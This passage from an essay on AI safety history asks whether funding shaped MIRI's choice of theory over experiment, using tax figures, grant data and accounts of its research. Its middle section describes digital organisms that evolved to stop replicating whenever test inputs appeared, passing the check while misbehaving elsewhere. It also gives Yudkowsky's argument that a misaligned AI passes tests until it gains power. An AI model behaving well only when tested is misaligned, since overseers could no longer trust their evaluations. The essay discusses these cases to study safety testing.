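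Somebody at the institute could have collected these stories. Lehman and colleagues did it by posting a request on the field's mailing lists, which brought in 90 submissions, and they included 32 anecdotes in the paper. This method was well suited to people who had no money and spent their days on mailing lists. Nobody at the institute tried it, which suggests that they were not looking for this kind of evidence, perhaps because Yudkowsky and his allies found the thought experiments convincing enough. People who were not convinced by thought experiments such as the one about molecular smiley faces might have found 32 real cases harder to dismiss.

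### Were the programs of the time worth testing?

There is a good argument that researchers could not have learned much about the danger Yudkowsky feared from experiments like the bicycle one. To replace people with mannequins, an AI would have to know that people existed and might stop it, make long-term plans, and have some means of carrying them out. An agent that receives five numbers about a bicycle can do none of this. Its failure was obvious to anyone who looked at a map of its route, and its designers could correct it by changing the reward. More experiments of this sort would have produced more obvious, correctable failures, but the danger was supposed to come from failures that nobody would notice in time.

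The data might also have been misleading. The theorem by Ng and colleagues guarantees that a bonus will not spoil a reward that was already right. It can't help a designer who has chosen the wrong reward, and choosing the right one is the main difficulty of Friendly AI. A safety group that began with toy programs could have solved the toy problem and wrongly believed it was making progress on Friendly AI.

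On this view, no realistic donation would have helped, because there was no suitable system to buy. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* reports that the US National Science Foundation, a government funder, spent $151 million in 2009 on the division that covers AI. That was about 240 times the institute's receipts for the year, yet it had not produced an AI that understood its own situation. If this view is right, the state of the technology was the main obstacle to experiments, and the institute's staff would have been right to do theory even with much more money.

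This argument is convincing for some of the dangers. No experiment in 2005 could have shown whether an AI would improve itself suddenly, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about, or whether one would learn to manipulate its keepers. The argument is weaker for the simpler question of whether a program that passes its tests will behave the same way afterward. Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment from the early 2000s that bears directly on this question.

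Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever one mutated, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then replication rates rose again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever those inputs appeared, so they looked dead in the test but still replicated quickly outside it.

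Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each lineage replicated in the normal environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

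These organisms did not plan or know that Ofria existed. He deleted every fast replicator that his test detected, so the only fast ones that survived were those it missed. This mechanism doesn't depend on intelligence, and a safety group could have studied it on a desktop computer. The obvious fix for the failure did not work. It is debatable how far this result applies to a much more capable AI, but researchers later found cheap experiments on small programs useful.

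The lack of suitable systems therefore explains why nobody tested the most extreme dangers, but not why nobody tested the milder ones or why a programmer on the institute's staff would have had nothing to do.

### Four groups with other funders

Other people were working on related problems with grants or university posts.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and his wife Susan, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, worked on "machine ethics", the attempt to make machines behave ethically. NSF granted them and their colleague Chris Armen $110,631 for 2005 and 2006, according to its award record, *SGER*. Their proposal promised working prototypes. The grant was modest compared with those in a 2007 call for proposals in computing, in which NSF expected to make up to 155 awards from $55 million, or about $355,000 each.

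They started with a medical dilemma in which a health worker must decide whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. They rated each choice from −2 to +2 on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. This gave 18 possible cases. They told a learning program the right answer in four of them, and it derived a rule that agreed with the consensus of ethicists on the other 14. The rule was to challenge a decision that was not fully the patient's own if accepting it would do any harm or give up a large benefit. They used the rule in a program that advised health workers, and again in one that reminded patients to take medicine and decided when to alert a doctor. By November 2010 they had also put an ethical principle into a robot, according to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010). A second NSF grant, of $76,243,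 followed in 2011.

This work was empirical, but limited. All 18 cases would have fit on one sheet of paper, and people supplied the ratings. If a program had learned a bad rule, an ethicist could have spotted the wrong answer immediately.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was concerned about armed robots. In July 2006 his college announced that the Department of Defense had awarded him $290,000 over three years through the US Army Research Office (*Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD*, 2006). *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports the results. His group first surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public online. In the survey, 56 percent objected to letting an autonomous robot take human life, and 66 percent wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. The group then mathematically described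 an "ethical governor", a part of the robot's control software that blocks any use of lethal force forbidden by the laws of war. They programmed it and tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. They also built a numerical model of guilt that altered the simulated robot's behavior.

Arkin used formal work, a survey and software experiments in one project. One of his papers appeared at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis in March 2008. Goertzel helped to start that conference series, so people close to the institute could see an example of cheap experimental work on machine ethics.

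But Arkin had chosen a much narrower problem. The U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot* quotes him as saying there was "no way" to give robots human moral reasoning any time soon. He wanted to find limited situations, such as clearing a room or guarding a perimeter, in which engineers could define the right action. Yudkowsky was looking for goals that would stay safe in an AI cleverer than its designers, and he had no solution to test on a simulated aircraft.

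The Future of Humanity Institute is the closest comparison because its researchers shared Yudkowsky's worry, though it was short of funds in its early years. Most of what it produced before 2013 was philosophy. In 2008 Bostrom and Sandberg wrote a long "roadmap" on copying a human brain into a computer, which reviewed the neuroscience and estimated the computing power required. They also did a little empirical work. At a 2008 conference they asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters, and the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. Oxford's computer science department could have taught them to train a small program, but Bostrom had set up the institute for philosophers and other scholars thinking about the long-term future, and they used the methods they knew.

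Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg worked on a general theory of intelligence at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland. Hutter's 62-page *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes an ideal agent, AIXI, which considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In 2003, Hutter hired Legg as a doctoral student and Jan Poland as a postdoctoral researcher to investigate the theory, according to his *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page*. The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the project, according to a 2004 notice reprinted in Hutter's *Marcus Hutter in the Press*.

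No computer can run AIXI, because it has infinitely many programs to consider. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2001) gives a limited version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. Each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. Even if *l* is only 100, about a dozen typed characters, that is roughly 10^30 × *t* steps, so a bigger grant would not have let Hutter test the agent directly.

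| Researchers | Funder | Sum | Method | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and Susan Anderson | NSF | $110,631 for 2005–2006; $76,243 from 2011 | Machine learning on cases with agreed answers | Medical advice and reminder programs; a robot |
| Arkin | US Army Research Office | $290,000 over three years | Survey, formal work and simulation | "Ethical governor" and a book |
| Future of Humanity Institute | James Martin, through Oxford | No figure | Mostly armchair theory, with a small survey | Papers, reports and an edited book |
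| Hutter and Legg | Swiss National Science Foundation | No figure | Formal work | Theory of AIXI |

### Money or the question

In these cases, the amount of funding is a poor guide to the method. The Andersons' first grant came to about $55,000 a year and Arkin's to about $97,000, and both teams built software. The Singularity Institute mostly wrote essays, even in 2009, when it had several times as much money. Arkin ran experiments on close to the $100,000 a year that, according to the original claim, pays only for thinking and writing.

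Researchers' views of the problem predict their methods much better than their funding does. The Andersons and Arkin each chose a narrow situation with agreed rules, and could program a machine to follow them. The two institutes asked about machines that did not exist yet, and wrote prose. Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence covering every possible environment, which calls for mathematics. De Blanc used a similar model of universal AI in his paper for the Singularity Institute, so Swiss state funding and $1,500 a month plus a bedroom supported the same kind of work.

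In Switzerland, the foundation that funded Hutter also paid for a one-year project in 2002 on learning methods by his IDSIA colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber. USI's *General methods for Search and reinforcement Learning* describes a program based on the same branch of mathematics as AIXI, which researchers were applying to games and robotics. But Schmidhuber wanted a method that would run on a real computer.

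Four groups is a small sample, and how people saw the problem depended partly on their jobs. Arkin had spent 20 years working on robots, so he naturally saw a robotics problem. The kind of funder may also matter even where the amount of funding does not. The Andersons had promised NSF prototypes, and the Army presumably wanted something it might one day use, while the Singularity Institute's donors let Yudkowsky decide. But the Swiss foundation's grant, also government money, paid for pure theory, so government grants did not always push researchers to build things.

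The work also cost more than the grants. Arkin's grant covered a tenth of his own time, three graduate students at half time and part of an undergraduate's time, and the simulator was his laboratory's existing software. Georgia Tech paid for the rest. The Singularity Institute would have had to buy all of this or do without it, and an experienced supervisor may have been the hardest part to replace. If the true cost was double the grant, or about $190,000 a year, the institute could not have afforded such a project in 2004. By 2007, its three largest donations would have paid for one and left $130,000.

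## 2013 to 2026: what MIRI did as its income grew

By 2013, when it was renamed MIRI, the institute was no longer poor. It took in $1.72 million that year and spent only $702,093, little more than half of what it had spent in 2012. It had stopped running the Singularity Summit, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which it had spun off, had taken over its classes in clear thinking. If lack of money had kept its researchers from running experiments, we would expect them to have started some once they could pay for them.

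The figures up to 2024 come from MIRI's tax returns, as extracted by ProPublica. The 2025 figures come from MIRI's *Financial Statements*, which also count gains on investments that MIRI had not yet sold.

| Year | Income (millions) | Spending (millions) | Net assets at year's end (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1.72 | $0.70 | $1.78 |
| 2014 | $1.13 | $0.95 | $2.19 |
| 2015 | $1.66 | $1.65 | $2.26 |
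| 2016 | $2.36 | $1.76 | $3.10 |
| 2017 | $5.94 | $2.12 | $7.65 |
| 2018 | $5.71 | $3.66 | $8.91 |
| 2019 | $4.76 | $6.05 | $8.62 |
| 2020 | $7.84 | $7.72 | $9.56 |
| 2021 | $25.56 | $6.81 | $29.61 |
| 2022 | $1.91 | $5.33 | $23.76 |
| 2023 | $1.86 | $6.88 | $19.66 |
| 2024 | $1.53 | $6.51 | $15.24 |
| 2025 | $4.58 | $7.66 | $12.37 |

From 2013 to 2018 MIRI left $7.7 million of its income unspent, about two-fifths of the total. The 2013 surplus alone could have paid for the $34,000 desktop experiment 30 times.

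Not all of this money was spare. Some came in windfalls that MIRI could not expect every year. MIRI lists among its largest contributors anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2017, 2018 and 2021, and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Donors also put conditions on some gifts, and those conditions still applied to $6.25 million of MIRI's assets at the end of 2024.

But MIRI often held more than the minimum it aims to keep in reserve, which is two years' spending (MIRI, 2025). It had two and a half years' worth at the end of 2013, three and a half at the end of 2017, and more than four at the end of 2021. In any of those years it could have employed an experimentalist without giving up a theorist. The reserve was lowest in 2015 and 2020, at about 16 and 15 months' spending.

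### The case for mathematics

In October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to ask what MIRI was working on and why. Two other critics came too: Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student there. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript the following January.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons, none of them about cost, for changing his focus from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013. He thought that nobody else would make the technical progress, and that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a Friendly AI. Technical problems also attracted more intelligent people and more interest from universities. Other groups had taken over the strategy and community-building work that the institute used to do.

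Yudkowsky's reasons were technical. He expected a powerful AI to rewrite its own code many times, and any rewrite could permanently change its goals. If each rewrite had a one in a thousand chance of doing so, the chance that the goals would survive a thousand rewrites would be about 37 percent (0.999^1000). He wanted the part of the AI that approves rewrites to work more like a theorem prover, so that the risk would not accumulate. He accepted that the AI would have to use probabilities to reason about the outside world.

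He also doubted that testing could show that an AI was safe. If somebody draws 1,000 good items at random from a barrel, the next one will probably be good too. But an AI that becomes far more intelligent is no longer in the situation its programmers tested it in. In his old example of the smiling faces, the AI can at first make people smile only by making them happy, so it passes every test until it can produce the faces directly.

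Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI with such a crude goal would be too badly made to become dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, but its programmers would have misunderstood what it was pursuing. An AI with false beliefs can notice and correct those beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but having the wrong goal doesn't cause such errors.

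This is a good argument against relying on tests to prove that a powerful AI is safe, but a weaker one against running tests at all. Somebody could have used small programs to study how often behavior changes with the situation. The digital organisms that behaved well only while Charles Ofria was testing them had already shown that this was possible.

MIRI also had a reason to start with problems that assume unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky compared designing a safe AI to designing a theorem prover. He thought a designer should first know how an ideal version would work with infinite computing power, a step that a bigger computer would not help with, and only then look for a practical approximation.

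Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems would need solving but wanted to wait for better tools. "The correct laboratory is the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI," he said. So he too assumed that the useful experiments lay in the future, which fits the explanation that there was nothing suitable to study yet.

Some of the conversation supports the explanation from skills instead. Yudkowsky thought that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections, had "lost". Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt also described programs meant to infer a driver's goals from their driving. Yudkowsky said he had not heard of that kind of reinforcement learning, though it was experimental work on a simple version of MIRI's own problem, how to get a machine to learn what people want. He was unlikely to spend new money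 on current experiments when he knew so little about them.

The two sides also disagreed about how to interest academics. According to a summary that all five participants approved (MIRI, 2014), Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English was enough, because academics are trained to turn a problem into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to make each problem precise, to the point of half solving it, before anybody outside could take it over, so on his view formal work was also a way to recruit.

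### What more money would buy in 2015

Nate Soares became executive director in 2015 and told donors that summer what MIRI would do at five levels of funding. Soares (2015) described them as follows:

| Raised | What MIRI would do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Expand to ten core researchers, and perhaps hire one or two type theorists to develop tools and code |
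| $1.5 million | Recruit top mathematicians from around the world and offer better pay |
| $3 million | Improve equipment, hold conferences and run programming tournaments |
| $6 million | Start a second research team with a different approach |

Type theory is a field between mathematics and computer science. The type theorists would have helped MIRI study programs that reason about themselves. Their code is the closest thing to an experiment in the first three rows of the table.

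This list is better evidence than a general complaint about poverty because it shows the order in which MIRI would have spent the money. Most of it would have gone to hiring more mathematicians. But Soares also wrote that the existing agenda was "not the only approach available" and that he would be thrilled to start a second team. So a lack of money was keeping MIRI from trying other methods, but only because it wanted to hire so many mathematicians first. In 2000, Yudkowsky had similarly ranked cognitive science below hiring more programmers.

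The fundraiser brought in $631,957, enough for the second level.

### Two theorems

One mathematical result from these years concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In MIRI's version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they move.

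A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a single extra space in the other program's code would prevent cooperation. It could instead run the other program to check whether that program cooperates. If the other program does the same, neither ever finishes.

Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benya Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky avoided both problems in a 2014 paper, "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma". They described a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

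Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, breaks the circle. It applies to formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving things. If a system can prove that "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the theorem guarantees that the system can prove the statement itself. The argument then goes like this:

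1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose that it is provable. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate. So if the statement is provable, it is true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2 itself, because the step follows from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each finds the proof, and both cooperate.

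This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different ways. As long as its axioms are sound, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The original proof assumed that the programs could search without a time limit, which no real program can do. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs with limited resources, in work that MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced.

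The other result is about uncertainty in mathematics. A person who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, as if the reasoner had already worked out everything that follows from the axioms.

"Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, approaches the problem by imagining a market where traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if somebody proves the statement and nothing if somebody disproves it, so its price works like a probability. Suppose that for each of many distant digits of pi, the market charges 20 cents for a share in "this digit is a 7." A trader can keep selling these shares at a profit, because only about one in ten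 will pay out.

Garrabrant and his coauthors wanted prices that nobody could exploit like this forever, meaning that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can set such prices. Each day it adds traders to a collection and finds prices at which their combined trades gain essentially nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The price of a provable statement then approaches $1, and the price for a distant digit of pi settles near 10 cents unless there is a fast way to predict the digit better than chance.

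The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, which its inventors did not intend. According to Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, the achievement was having a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, when nobody at MIRI could write one down a few years earlier.

These two papers had six and five authors, while de Blanc and Yudkowsky had usually written alone. Money helped MIRI bring researchers together at workshops, one of which, in November 2012, led to Christiano's work on probability in mathematics. By mid-2015 MIRI had a team of three researchers, who had published five papers at four conferences in the previous year. The extra income seems to have changed who wrote the papers more than how they did the research.

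The theorems also brought in money. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of the work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) that its advisers' opinions on balance still left it skeptical. MIRI had chosen mathematics while Open Philanthropy doubted that approach, so Open Philanthropy's preferences can't explain the choice, though the larger grant did reward it.

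### A second agenda, for machine learning

In 2016 MIRI tried to broaden its research. Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch wrote a new agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", about AI that learns from data, as the leading programs of the time did. One problem it covered was how to make a program notice when its training examples fit more than one rule, and ask which was intended. Yudkowsky had illustrated this difficulty ten years earlier with his fifteen pictures.

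The machine learning agenda was mostly theoretical, and MIRI did not pursue it for long. Taylor, its lead author, left MIRI in 2017. When Soares described MIRI's work in November 2018, he mentioned the older mathematical research and a new private program, and wrote that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks". By then MIRI had $8.9 million in net assets, so it had not dropped machine learning for lack of money.

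### Programmers, in private

MIRI turned to software when it became richer. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it announced "a stronger push to experiment" with ideas by implementing them, and advertised for exceptional software engineers. It wrote that it could expand quickly if it found suitable people.

Soares described the new work in general terms. MIRI would build software to test its researchers' intuitions, and tools to repeat the process quickly. It hoped to find a new basis for optimization, the search for good solutions, that would be easier to understand than gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments that each reduce the network's errors. The researchers would also put some alignment problems into working programs for the first time.

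This timing fits the claim that funding determined the choice of method. In 2015 Soares had wanted $6 million to start a second approach, and in 2017 MIRI's income reached $5.9 million. He wrote in 2018 that MIRI's financial success was enough for it to attack the problem from "new and different directions, in addition to the old", and linked the change to his earlier promises to donors. On this evidence, money did allow MIRI to do more experimental work, but the amount needed was about 60 times the $100,000 a year in the original claim.

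Soares also gave reasons unrelated to income. Fallenstein had begun an earlier version of the work about three years before, when MIRI was much poorer. Progress in machine learning had alarmed many of the staff, who wanted to move faster. Most importantly, they now had a research plan in which ordinary good engineers could be useful. Until then, Soares wrote, they had only known how to speed up their research with an unusual "breed of mathematician". If he was right, the same money would have bought less software a few years earlier, because nobody at MIRI would have known what to ask programmers to write.

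The programmers were expensive. Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell, joined in 2018. MIRI (2018) announced his hiring on the same day it published a review, in which it explained that its new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. According to the tax returns, Kmett was paid $428,513 in 2019 and $599,902 in 2021, when Yudkowsky earned $166,490. Pay for non-executive employees rose from $864,521 in 2017 to $3.7 million in 2020.

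Even this experimental work was mathematical. The staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and often thought about it in terms of type theory. Soares warned that the new methods would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. He judged the software by how much it helped with "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense.

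Outsiders could not judge the new research because MIRI decided to keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that a good theory of how to make AI safe might also help somebody make it more powerful, and found that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about publication. He expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, and said this and similar drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. MIRI could accept these drawbacks now that money was less of a problem. Because the experiments were private, anyone who counts only published papers will underestimate how much MIRI's methods changed.

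### The program fails while MIRI is rich

In December 2020 Soares reported that the private project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. He also felt that progress had been too slow, given how soon powerful AI might arrive.

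Money was not on his list. The same announcement, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. MIRI did not hold a fundraiser, partly because of this support and partly because it did not yet have a plan to offer donors. It had spent $19.5 million in total from 2017 to 2020, so the private program cost no more than that.

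The following year MIRI received $25.6 million, by far the largest income in its history. It scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy, and its spending fell to $5.3 million in 2022. A group that had been waiting for money to run experiments would have started them when it arrived. Machine learning systems were also much more capable by then, so the old complaint that there was nothing to study was becoming harder to defend. MIRI had money for several kinds of work but no longer had a line of research that its leaders believed in.

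MIRI had not adopted other groups' methods either. In the 2020 announcement, it wrote that its next projects were unlikely to resemble the directions popular elsewhere. Its favorite public work from that year was again theoretical: Garrabrant's new framework for describing agents and their surroundings, and a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be wrong.

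### From research to public warning

MIRI next shifted its main effort away from alignment research. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now try to persuade governments and the public to stop the race to build superhuman AI.

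Neither the cost of research nor a wish to please donors led MIRI to take up advocacy. It had $19.7 million in net assets at the end of 2023, and before its 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, it wrote that it did not know how many past supporters would pay for communication and policy work.

According to MIRI's accounts, its spending on research fell from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, while its spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. The 2025 outreach total included $350,309 for advertising, up from $250 the year before. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller.

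What MIRI called "research" had changed too. According to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, research meant work on technical questions relevant to regulation. The publications listed there include one on how countries could verify agreements about AI development and two on what safety tests can and cannot establish. MIRI continued a small amount of alignment research, but it was no longer mainly proving theorems, and the total for research in its accounts does not show this change.

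MIRI wanted $6 million from the fundraiser and raised $3.4 million, including a matching grant. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that together these gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Well funded again, MIRI planned to hire writers, policy specialists and people to follow the news. In 2026 it also launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

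### Did early poverty fix the method?

Lack of money could still explain MIRI's choice of method, though less directly. Perhaps the institute took up theory because it could afford nothing else, then continued out of habit when it had more money. Theory attracted people who liked it, and they decided which problems were interesting and whom to hire. When the large donations arrived, they spent the money on more people like themselves. This would be path dependence, in which an early circumstance continues to affect choices after it has disappeared.

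MIRI's recruitment gives the idea some support. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a 2012 plan, called for "superhero mathematicians" at the level of medalists in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They also had to be altruistic, trustworthy, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI. The plan said there might be almost no such people on Earth, so the institute would find people with the mathematical ability and train them in the rest.

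That filter would have excluded many good experimentalists. One commenter, a medalist in a different science olympiad, thought it was a poor way to find committed, rational people. Another asked why the team should have only one person with a philosophical bent, and who would catch that person's mistakes. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit" with its taste in research, and that many of the staff had backgrounds in physics or an interest in formal logic. The choice of Haskell and type theory for the private software seems to reflect the same taste.

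But the dates are a problem for this explanation. When the institute was poorest, between 2002 and 2004, it was trying to recruit programmers for a seed AI. By the time it sought olympiad medalists, it was taking in more than $1 million a year. If the institute had ended up with mathematicians because it was poor, they should have joined during the poor years, but most of them joined later and for a salary.

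MIRI also changed direction, hiring engineers after 2017 and building policy and communications teams after 2022. A reader replying to Malo Bourgon wondered whether people recruited for technical ability could do such different work. MIRI dealt with this partly by hiring others, and Soares and Yudkowsky themselves became public spokesmen. Since MIRI could change its habits twice in six years, habit was probably not the only thing that had kept it from training neural networks.

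Another version of the funding explanation fits the dates better. Because the institute could support only one researcher in 2003, Yudkowsky had no colleagues to argue with, and everyone who came later joined an organization he had already shaped. Lack of money could have mattered in this way even if he would have preferred theory at any level of income, since colleagues might have persuaded or overruled him. This explanation is very hard to test using MIRI alone, because MIRI is a single case and Yudkowsky never left.

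Two kinds of evidence would make path dependence more convincing. Letters from 2003 to 2006 in which a capable experimentalist who wanted to join turned the job down over pay would show that lack of money affected who joined. Hiring records after 2013 could show whether the mathematicians then on staff rejected applicants who wanted to run experiments, and on what grounds. The explanation needs both, because without the early letters, the later rejections would show only that MIRI had strong preferences about research methods.

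At MIRI, where he worked until at least 2022, Evan Hubinger mostly wrote theoretical analyses of proposals for making AI safe. He later ran experiments on language models at Anthropic. If many former staff made the same switch soon after leaving, it would suggest that MIRI's habits had kept them from running experiments. But they also moved to places with large AI models to study, at a time when those models were improving fast, which could explain the switch too. A better comparison would be with colleagues who stayed at MIRI and had the money to rent similar models.

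It would also help to compare MIRI with a group that shared Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI but was well funded from the start. If that group also began with theorems, early poverty would not be needed to explain MIRI's choice. The case for path dependence would be much stronger if the group began with experiments on the kinds of programs MIRI could have used.

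## 2014 to 2026: how experimental safety research was funded

In 2014 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all the work on the dangers of advanced AI, and together they spent $1.75 million on it. Sebastian Farquhar gathered the field's budgets for AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) and estimated that spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By then more than 50 organizations had a program on AI safety.

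His budget lines also show the rough split by method. The last column below adds up the budgets of the teams at DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley that he listed under deep reinforcement learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns from rewards.

| Year | All AI safety (millions) | MIRI's main research program (millions) | Deep reinforcement learning teams (millions) |
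|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 | $0.95 | None |
| 2015 | $3.28 | $1.65 | $0.70 |
| 2016 | $6.56 | $1.75 | $1.65 |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 | $2.00 | $2.60 |

The company figures are the weakest part of these estimates. Farquhar asked researchers roughly how much of their time went to safety, and assumed that each full-time person cost a company $300,000, including computing. At that rate, the companies' share for 2016 would cover about five people. Most of DeepMind's new staff arrived only at the end of that year. The 2015 total includes $150,000 for OpenAI, which was founded that December. Farquhar also warned that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might appear to cost ten times as much without doing any more work.

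He left out computer scientists whose work on related problems, such as software verification, was not motivated by AI safety, so the table covers people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety. In two years, funding for their experimental work grew from nothing to about as much as MIRI's mathematics received.

### The grants of 2015

Much of the new money for universities came from a grant program run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn had helped to found. After the institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research. About 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million, and 37 won grants.

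The Future of Life Institute has given the total as both $7.1 million and $6.5 million, while the amounts listed in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.7 million. Bostrom received $1.5 million of this for a center on AI strategy, and $449,000 paid for conferences and training. The other $4.76 million went to 32 research projects, an average of about $149,000 each.

The table covers the first 12 projects in alphabetical order by surname, which is a fair sample because surnames are unrelated to research methods. It sorts the projects by the work the researchers promised, according to the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

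| Main method promised | Lead researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments or data collection | Conitzer, Evans, Grace, Herd | $574,922 |
| Algorithms or software, often with guarantees | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon | $550,813 |
| Theory of how to control future AI | Christiano, Fallenstein | $300,000 |
| Law, strategy and risk models | Asaro, Baum, Cotton-Barratt | $336,644 |

Seth Herd, for example, planned to run a simplified model of the brain's motivational system and see whether its goals drifted as it learned. Owain Evans planned to infer people's preferences from their choices, allowing for habits such as procrastination, and compare the results with what people said they wanted. Some of the sorting is debatable. Owen Cotton-Barratt's risk model would have used expert opinions, which are a kind of data, and anyone who designs an algorithm will probably test it.

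About a third of the money in the sample went to experiments or data, so the new money did not push the field toward one method. Two grants outside the sample show that price had little to do with the choice of method. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to program toy agents that reason about changing their own code, a problem on which earlier researchers had produced only "pen-and-paper proofs". His grant was close to the $34,000 that a desktop experiment would have cost in 2005. Benya Fallenstein at MIRI received $250,000 for toy models and formal foundations on related problems.

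Bas Steunebrink received $196,650 at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Hutter had developed AIXI. He argued that proofs about self-improving machines depend on unrealistic assumptions, and wanted to let a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that worked. He and Fallenstein had similar budgets and the same worry, but disagreed about whether mathematics could address it.

Few of the projects were about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that was then transforming AI. The two most clearly about it, led by Fuxin Li and Kaj Sotala, received $141,642 in total, about 3 percent of the project money. GiveWell's Open Philanthropy project added $1,186,000 to the program and explained its decision in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell thought that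 this pressure to keep budgets small, together with the long application, might have led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw, and might partly explain the shortage of deep learning projects.

The applicants' withdrawals are some of the better evidence that small sums can steer a field's methods. Deep learning researchers had other options, so a small grant was not worth pursuing, while $50,000 could still attract a theorist. GiveWell had not been able to ask the applicants why they withdrew, but the grants were small. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the funder was surprised to find that many of the three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost.

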